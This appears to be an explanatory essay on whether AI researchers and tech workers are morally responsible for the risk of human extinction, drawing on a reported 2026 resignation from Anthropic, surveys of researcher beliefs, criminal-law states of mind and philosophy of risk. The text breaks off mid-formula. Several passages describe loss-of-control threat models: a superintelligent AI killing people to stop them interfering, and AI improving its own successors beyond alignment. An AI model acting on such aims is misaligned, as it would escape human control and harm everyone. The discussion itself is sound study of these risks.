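# The moral responsibility of AI researchers and tech workers for the risk of human extinction

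## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Many of the people who build advanced AI say there is some chance it will wipe out humanity. Critics conclude that these people, and others who keep the industry going, are knowingly helping to bring about everyone's extinction, including their own. Whether the charge is fair depends on facts about AI, on what its builders believe, and on older questions in moral philosophy about risk, consent and how blame is shared. The charge goes back some years, but it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

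### The resignation and the replies

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for four months at Anthropic. Both are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. In pretraining, developers train a model on enormous quantities of text, images and code before tuning it for particular tasks. This is part of capabilities work, the research and engineering that aims to make models more powerful, as distinct from safety work, which aims to make them behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do.

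When he left, he posted a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that some of the executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

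Reports differ on the day the thread was posted. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives a Monday, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) give Tuesday, 8 September. The copy of the post embedded in TheWrap's article is dated 9 September, which rules out Monday but fits late Tuesday in the United States if the timestamp is in Greenwich time.

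Coxon accused the two companies of different faults. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that no rival will act responsibly and that they must therefore reach advanced AI first. If he is right, Anthropic is more open to the accusation of acting knowingly. Failing to take in a danger is a kind of carelessness, but seeing it clearly and going ahead is closer to recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm.

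This is one man's impression, though, after a short time at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He objects to Anthropic entering the race at all, and he reported no particular act of misconduct. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the label "whistleblower" because, he says, he only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

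Two colleagues who had not resigned then backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he thinks the risk from present models is low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern generally rises with seniority. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors. He also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he does safety research in the hope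 of making the worst outcomes less likely.

These replies set the episode apart from earlier ones. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier companies since 2023. A company can attribute a resignation to one person's disaffection, but that is harder when the head of its own alignment team publicly agrees. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people who build AI believe in the danger, but they did not endorse the whole thread. Neither wrote that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to denying it. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic responded by stressing the strength of its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

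The underlying fear is that people will lose control of AI. Developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour directly, and their methods can "nudge" it towards better conduct, in Marks's word, but can't make it dependable. Goedecke explains that a system much more capable than people, with aims alien to theirs, might kill everyone, either deliberately, to stop them getting in its way, or incidentally, as road builders pave over an anthill. Hubinger is particularly worried that AI systems will soon improve their own successors, so that superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

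### Earlier forms of the charge

The companies' own leaders had warned publicly of the danger more than three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the letter a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. Coxon would later say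 much the same about their successors and colleagues.

The statement blamed nobody, but it makes ignorance a poor excuse for anyone who has since held a senior post in these firms. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested that the statement might be hype, and cited critics who pointed to harms that AI already causes, such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data.

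In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it, and they call for an international halt to development. The 2023 signatories described extinction as a risk to manage, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as close to certain if such a system is built. If they are right, people can't justify joining the race to build superintelligence by saying they will be the most careful, because a system built carefully would also kill everyone.

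The protest group Stop AI says more bluntly that OpenAI is "knowingly risking everyone's lives". In a reply to Hubinger and Marks titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that representatives of an American company were claiming to build what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction. He added that they had declared no interest in stopping. This is unfair to Marks, whose post says that many staff want to slow down and links to an open letter saying so.

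### The argument in six premises

People who discuss this subject usually make several claims without distinguishing them. When separated, the claims form an argument with six premises, each of which can be tested against a different set of facts or theories.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI carries a serious extinction risk. | Do the people building AI know that it could kill everyone? |
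| 2. The people who build it know this. | Do the people building AI know that it could kill everyone? |
| 3. Imposing such a risk on people who have not consented is wrong. | Can it be right to impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it? |
| 4. Each builder contributes to the risk. | Does one researcher's work make any difference? |
| 5. Those who contribute share the blame. | Can someone share the blame without making a difference? How is responsibility divided between companies, executives, staff and governments? What responsibility do users and other tech workers bear? |
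| 6. "Others would do it anyway" does not excuse them. | Does one researcher's work make any difference? Is the race a collective action problem, and does that excuse anyone? |

The critics conclude that each builder is to blame for helping to put everyone's life at risk. What a worried employee or the critics themselves should do about it is a separate question, covered in the sections on quitting and the effects of blame.

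One of the first two premises can be true without the other. Newport doubts that systems built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he rejects a large part of premise 1, but he is as angry as anyone. His position is coherent, because a man who drives past a school believing his brakes have failed acts badly even if they work. Showing that the danger is smaller than the builders believe would therefore not fully clear them if they continue despite that belief.

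The argument depends heavily on premise 3, which is too simple as it stands. Drivers impose some risk on pedestrians without asking, and few people call that wrong. A defender of the builders will say that the benefits matter too. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives this as the first of three reasons for continuing, citing Amodei's hope of a world without poverty or disease, and comments that such a decision arguably deserves a more democratic process. Coxon himself allows that rushing to solve alignment could in principle be justified, but he sets a very high standard. He wrote that it "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

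The second reason NDTV reports is that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. This bears on premise 3, because a risk taken to avoid a larger one is easier to defend, and on premise 4, because it suggests that some people inside the companies are lowering the risk. The word "builder" covers different kinds of work. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, while Marks hopes that his research makes catastrophe less likely. If he is right, he contributes to the company while reducing the danger it creates. He might be wrong, for instance if safety research mainly helps people at a company build faster with a clearer conscience.

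The third reason is the race between companies, each of which expects someone else to get there anyway if it slows down, and so prefers to be first. According to Premise 6, this excuses no one. Philosophers discuss the individual form of the excuse as replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Coxon was referring to this excuse when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

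### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has more than one meaning, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist. The driver is causally responsible because his driving brought about the injury. He also has blame responsibility if he can justifiably be blamed for what he did or failed to do. He may be blameless if his brakes failed without warning, but not if he had been drinking. A bystander with a phone caused nothing and did nothing wrong, but she ought to call an ambulance because she is there and can. She has forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to help prevent or repair a harm whether or not one is to blame for it.

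Coxon's case shows how the three kinds of responsibility can differ. His pretraining work is part of the causal history of whatever OpenAI's models go on to do. How much he can be blamed depends on what he knew and what he could have done instead. A friend recalls urging him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, and he did not leave it then. His forward-looking responsibility does not depend on how much he is to blame. He has reason enough to help because he knows how these companies work and people will listen to him. Similar reasons apply to regulators who have never trained a model.

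### A strong version and a weak one

On the strong version of the charge, AI's builders are like killers. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, an online forum comment, asks readers to call builders evil. It argues that anyone who says the industry recklessly endangers every child but declines to judge the people who work in it looks like a hypocrite.

The point about consistency has some merit. But even if all six premises are true, they do not make anyone a killer. Killing requires a death, and the extinction has not happened and may never happen. Nor does anyone involved intend it. Hubinger and Marks say they believe there is a chance of catastrophe, so "knowingly building extinction" overstates their stated view, and "knowingly risking" it is closer. The nearest ordinary wrong is drunk driving, which is wrong even when the driver gets home without hitting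 anyone. A supporter of the strong version can reply that scale changes the comparison. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and it seems odd to treat that as less serious than an ordinary murder merely because it is a gamble. This reply has force against the industry as a whole, but much less against a single engineer until someone shows how much she contributes to the risk.

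In the weak version, builders owe the public a justification and some action. This requires that the risk be more than negligible, and that the builders know of it and have some influence over what happens. It does not require premise 5, because it rests mainly on forward-looking responsibility. An engineer whom the company could replace tomorrow may still owe her neighbours an explanation of what she is doing and why. Coxon's own appeal to researchers was of this kind. He asked them to "call for different conditions" and did not call them murderers.

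Some builders have begun to meet the demand. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories; Nolan gives more than 1,300. Marks's post is also a public justification. The weak version becomes demanding if a letter and a post are not enough from people who continue the same work.

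Both versions have to account for the fact that extinction would kill the builders too. Unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of where he dumps waste, an AI researcher and her children face the same danger as everyone else. This makes it less likely that she is acting from indifference and more likely that she is acting from sincere conviction, though it could equally suggest that she does not quite believe what she says. It does not settle whether she is to blame, because she can accept the risk only for herself. A drunk driver's willingness to risk his own life does not excuse endangering a cyclist. The gains are also uneven. Employees may hold shares in companies that, on the figures Nolan reports, hope to list at valuations above a trillion dollars, while most of the people who would die with them have no shares and no say in what the companies do.

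## Do the people building AI know that it could kill everyone?

Knowingly risking everyone's death is different from knowingly causing it. Criminal lawyers have terms for this difference that help show what premise 2 can claim.

### Four states of mind

The usual American source for that vocabulary is the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but many states have copied from it. Under the Code, the degree of fault depends on what was in a person's mind when she acted.

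| State of mind | What it requires when the result is a death | An AI builder who would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She acts in order to cause the death. | Someone who wants humanity gone |
| Knowledge | She is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. | Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, and helps to build it anyway |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. | Someone who believes there is a 10% chance and carries on without a good enough reason |
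| Negligence | She ought to be aware of such a risk but is not. | Someone who ignores warnings that a reasonable colleague would have looked into |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is far from practically certain that everyone will die, so under the Code she does not knowingly cause extinction even if it follows. She is at most reckless, and only if the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient, aware that one in ten such patients dies on the table, consciously takes a 10% risk of death and does nothing wrong. AI builders' beliefs can't settle whether they have as good a reason as the surgeon.

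Under the Code, a reckless killing still counts as murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life, and American courts have convicted people of murder after games of Russian roulette. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives about a 17% chance of death, which is close to the odds some builders give that AI will kill everyone. One difference is that the builders say they have a good reason to take the risk, while a roulette player has none.

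### What AI researchers believe

The largest body of evidence concerns AI researchers in general. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times. Grace explains in the project's *FAQ* that her team writes to everyone it can reach who has published in certain leading journals or conferences. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, and the team pays participants. Among other things, the team asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents get a version limited to the next hundred years, and others get one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

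The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the median answer to the general version of the question was 5%. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and the same median. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean among the 1,321 people who answered the general version in 2023 was 16.2%. It was higher than the median because a minority gave much higher figures.

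AI Impacts ran the latest wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

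The 2022 wave had already produced the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It came from the version of the question about control, which had a median answer of 10% from only 162 people. AI Impacts explains that the number of respondents is low because the team shows each version to a random subset, and that nearly everyone answers the version they see. A random sample of 162 is small but usable, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on the share who gave 10% or more.

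The slogan had more serious problems than its sample. People who repeated it had picked the version of the question with the highest median answer, and they often left out the words about disempowerment. That median was also twice as high as the one for the general version, which is hard to reconcile because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. By December 2024 the slogan had become roughly accurate for the three versions combined, as long as it included the words about disempowerment.

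Those words may matter a great deal, because someone who thinks that AI could permanently take power from humanity, but would probably leave people alive, can answer 10% while putting literal extinction far lower. Grace says she can't tell how respondents divide their answers, but that there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe there means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction is much worse than that, so a typical expert should give it a lower chance.

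### What company staff believe

Portfolio also reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a random sample of these companies' staff, so the available evidence is testimony from people who chose to speak.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He gave no timeframe, so his 50% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda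 of DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives the highest of these estimates, 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a second-hand account in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

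Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they are not representative and that safety teams are over-represented. This kind of selection can change the results a lot. People at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives self-selection as one likely reason. The twelve interviews therefore show that some builders believe the risk is grave, but they provide little evidence of how many do.

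The views of the most senior people matter more, since they decide what the companies build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" days before Coxon resigned and, as Financial Express (2026) reports, warned that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Coxon's claim that many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes therefore can't be true of him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes a stronger warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

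There is good evidence that many leaders of AI development, and many people who work on AI safety, believe the danger is real. Nobody has measured what the rest of the staff believe. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, junior engineers worry less than the senior people quoted in newspapers.

Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, but the summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which ends in only a few years. In a follow-up that Financial Express reproduces, he made clear that he fears future self-improving AI rather than present models.

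The clarification matters because a person is reckless about the risks that her own conduct creates. An engineer finishing the next version of Claude may believe that this version will kill nobody. She can accept Hubinger's 10% estimate for the decade and still deny that she is taking a 10% risk by doing her job. But her denial is weaker if he is right that superintelligence will arrive through models helping to build their successors. Improving a present model would then bring the dangerous one closer, though perhaps very little, and an engineer who believes this can't treat her own release as separate from that danger.

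### Researchers and critics who doubt the risk

Plenty of competent people think the danger is small or unreal. LeCun, whose credentials match those of Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed it for years. The 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and academia interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether self-improvement would run away at all. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that human-level AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Only 7.8%, though, found it not at all plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

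Extinction is also not most researchers' main worry. In the December 2024 survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about other things, so these results don't contradict the AI Impacts figures. But they make it unlikely that the typical AI researcher thinks every day that her work may kill her.

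The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in 2024, arguing that nobody can estimate such a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a probability. They argued that any number people give is therefore a personal hunch.

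The surveys give this objection some support. In the December 2024 wave, the median answer was 2042 when researchers were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when they were asked when every occupation could be automated. Grace also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that only one study has found this effect. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they are useful for refuting the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

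That reply is enough for the charge of recklessness, which does not require an exact figure. A driver who hears his brakes grinding is reckless if he drives on, even if he doesn't know how likely they are to fail. But the objection does damage arguments that multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. If the 10% is a hunch, so is the figure of 800 million expected deaths. The objection also casts doubt on the word "know", because even a sincere and widely shared hunch is not knowledge. Premise 2 is safer if it says that many builders believe there is a serious risk and have enough reason to take that belief seriously.

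Other critics suspect that the warnings are a kind of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. They also suspect that rules about distant dangers may suit large firms better than rules about the harms they cause now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that concern with speculative scenarios draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence against the cruder version of the advertising charge, since most people who publish at the venues surveyed have no frontier company to promote. The results don't depend on activists either. In 2023 the respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Suspicion is more reasonable towards people inside the companies. In an interview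 with Palisade, Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

It is odd to defend the people building AI by calling their warnings about extinction hype. If they don't believe those warnings, they are not being reckless about extinction, but they are frightening the public for money.

Newport instead thinks that the builders are sincere and that an ideology of technological salvation has misled them. In his account, the alarming systems are simple programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and carry it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He argues that the dangerous ones are the few that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days, and that companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue. He gives no figures for the revenue claim,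 which is doubtful because customers may pay a good deal for agents that can work unsupervised for days.

Newport and Hubinger disagree less than the tone of Newport's essay suggests. Neither thinks that today's models will kill everyone. They disagree about whether such systems can improve themselves until they are capable of it, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the research group METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more and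 better evidence. Anthropic's staff can see the redacted data and Newport can't, so their fear is harder for outsiders to dismiss, and they are also less able to claim ignorance.

### When ignorance excuses

Some people building AI may have no view about whether it could cause human extinction, or may think the idea absurd. Ignorance is often a good excuse. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a bottle that someone else mislabelled is not to blame. But ignorance is a bad excuse when it is the person's own fault, and philosophers disagree about when that is so.

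Holly Smith's 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance" describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith divides the story into an earlier "benighting act", in which he fails to inform himself, and a later act that he does not realise is wrong. He is to blame for not reading the journal, but Smith finds it much harder to say why he should also be to blame for giving the oxygen, since he was trying to help the child.

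In two papers from 2003 and 2004, Gideon Rosen drew the more radical conclusion that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for acting wrongly. He argued that a person who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance. That depends on an earlier failure, such as not asking an obvious question. But she may not have realised that she ought to ask, in which case we have to look further back again. The search can end only at a moment when she knew that she was doing wrong and did it anyway, and Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that there was such a moment.

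William FitzPatrick answered in 2008 that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or a refusal to listen, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. The law is closer to his view. A person can be negligent without ever knowingly doing wrong, because the test is what a reasonable person would have noticed.

An engineer who makes training runs faster at a frontier company may never have thought about extinction, but she has had plenty of warning. Her own chief executive may have signed the 2023 statement, and more than a thousand people in jobs like hers signed the letter of July 2026. On FitzPatrick's view, and by the ordinary standard of negligence, she should have spent some time finding out whether they had a point. Rosen would excuse her if she sincerely took the warnings for marketing and it never occurred to her that she had a duty to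 check.

In Smith's example, it also matters what the engineer would have learned if she had looked. The doctor would have found clear advice in his journal to use less oxygen. The engineer would have found a median estimate of 10% and a long dispute over whether that number means anything, with distinguished people on both sides. She might have kept doing the same work even after reading all of it. If so, she is still to blame for not looking, but her failure to look doesn't explain why she kept working.

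Her position is worse if she has avoided the subject because she suspects what she would find. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated it as equivalent to knowledge when a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. An engineer who vaguely fears that her colleagues are right might not meet that test, because she may not think it highly probable that they are. But recklessness requires only that she be aware of a substantial risk and disregard it. If her suspicion amounts to awareness of such a risk, she was never ignorant in the relevant sense. Even on Rosen's theory, she is blameworthy if she knew she ought to read the arguments and chose not to.

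A different engineer has read them and sincerely puts the risk near zero. She is not reckless, because she is not consciously disregarding anything, but she may still be negligent. In 1877 the philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sincerely believes it is safe when it sails, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. An engineer whose shares would make her rich has a similar motive to be reassured. She should ask whether she would find the same arguments convincing if she worked somewhere else.

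She can reply that LeCun reached the same view, and that 49% of the researchers in the latest survey gave the danger less than a 10% chance. Her belief, unlike the shipowner's, is within the range of informed opinion, but being almost certain of it is harder to defend. If she allows only a 5% chance that the colleagues who say 10% are right, and otherwise counts the risk as zero, her own estimate should be 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, a one in 200 chance that everyone dies. The Code does not define "substantial" with a number, but few people would board an aircraft with those odds of a fatal crash.

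People can also be ignorant about morality. An Anthropic researcher may accept the 10%, sincerely believe that the world is safer if a careful company builds powerful AI first, and be wrong. For Rosen, moral mistakes excuse people just as factual ones do, so she is not to blame for acting on that belief unless she came to hold it by knowingly doing something wrong earlier. Many people will think this excuses too much, since it would also excuse the sincere believers behind some of history's worst acts. She has less of an excuse under the Code, because she is aware of the risk and the jury decides whether taking it was justifiable, whatever she believes.

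## Can it be right to impose a risk of extinction on people who have not agreed to it?

Few passengers would let a taxi driver jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes if the jump had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this driver with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, deciding whether to release a more powerful model. The driver comes out better because he at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

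But far more than five minutes is at stake in AI, and we can't work out from the comparison how much benefit would make the risk acceptable. Philosophers have several theories about this, which lead to different conclusions even for an ordinary risk like driving.

### Expected deaths

Under the simplest theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. The figure of 800 million expected deaths comes from this method (0.10 × 8 billion). It is an average over two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which AI kills no one, not a prediction that 800 million people will die. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so 800 million is roughly thirteen years of deaths worldwide.

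The same method shows what benefits could outweigh that loss. Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left. A 10% chance of losing them reduces her expected remaining life by four years. To break even, she would have to gain about four and a half years from AI in the 90% of cases in which she survives. The World Health Organization estimated that global life expectancy rose by five years between 2000 and 2015. By this reckoning, it would be rational to accept a 10% chance of extinction for a similar gain, even though the world achieved that one without taking such a risk.

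The calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. A 10% chance of preventing those lives is an expected loss of a quadrillion lives, which would far outweigh any gain to people alive now. But philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people, but he now thinks it is an impractical detour, because people already alive have reason enough to object to being killed by 2030.

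He is also wary of relying on expected value when probabilities are tiny, because multiplying them by enormous losses leads to paradoxes in decision theory. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and he gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive. This worry hardly applies to a 10% risk of extinction, where the main doubt is whether the estimate is accurate.

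Some people would instead set a limit on the acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Real risks would be less independent, since a harmless model is some evidence that a similar one will be harmless too. Still, a company that only asks whether its next model is safe enough can accumulate a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

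William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes a stricter rule in *Principles for the AGI Race*, which rejects any significant risk to others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong by more than that. Benefits ten times as large might be, if independent reviewers had checked the case. Using the numbers above, a tenfold margin would require 44 extra years of life for each survivor, which a cure for ageing might provide but a better programming assistant would not.

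### Rights, and the problem of driving

Expected-value calculations leave out who bears a risk and who gains from it. Many people think that gambling with someone's life wrongs that person even when the odds are good, because the life is theirs. This suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Robert Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how hard it is to say what the limits of such a right are. If it covered every risk, however small, it would forbid driving, flying a plane over a house or lighting a stove in a block of flats. Häggström points out that even crossing the street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.

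The right not to be put at risk can't depend only on the size of the risk. A man who fires a rifle into the air for fun endangers his neighbours very little, but he still acts wrongly. If the right did protect people only against large risks, AI would look far worse than driving. The World Health Organization counts about 1.19 million road deaths a year, which gives the average person roughly a 0.15% chance of dying in traffic in any decade. Hubinger's estimate for AI over the next decade is more than sixty times higher.

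In a 2003 paper, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that a person's right not to be put at risk by others can be overridden only if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. It is not enough for society to gain overall if she loses. Driving can pass this test. A pedestrian may be hit by a van, but vans also bring her food, an ambulance will come if she falls ill, and she can drive on the same terms as everyone else.

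AI development does not currently meet the conditions for imposing such a risk. A subsistence farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco, but she has no shares in his company and no say in what it does. A defender can reply that she might gain more than he does, because she is poorer and more likely to die young of a curable disease. That could be true, and the risk would be easier to justify if someone had arranged for the cures to reach her, but at present she has no guarantee of any benefit.

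Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon apply another test, under which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so the total of 800 million expected deaths is irrelevant. Imposing the risk is wrong if any single person can reasonably object to a 10% chance of her own death, given what others would lose if her objection prevailed.

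The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, a contractualist, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that being put at risk is bad for a person even if no harm follows, because it diminishes her autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe paths across it, even if she never steps on a trap. AI is an extreme case because it would leave no safe path. People who fear traffic can avoid busy roads, but they could not move out of reach of a hostile superintelligence.

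Contractualism allows some deadly risks. A vaccine that will kill one child in a million may be permissible if every child is safer with it than without it, because no parent could reasonably object beforehand. A contractualist might also have to allow building superintelligence if it improved every person's prospects in the same way, and Bostrom has tried to show that it could.

### The cost of delay

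Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play stays healthy, whereas without superintelligence 170,000 people a day go on dying of disease and old age. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

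In his first, very simple model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the risk would have to be below one in three.

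This model offers only two choices, to launch now or never. In his second, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting has a price, because 2.5% of people die each year in the model. The best delay, *t*, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

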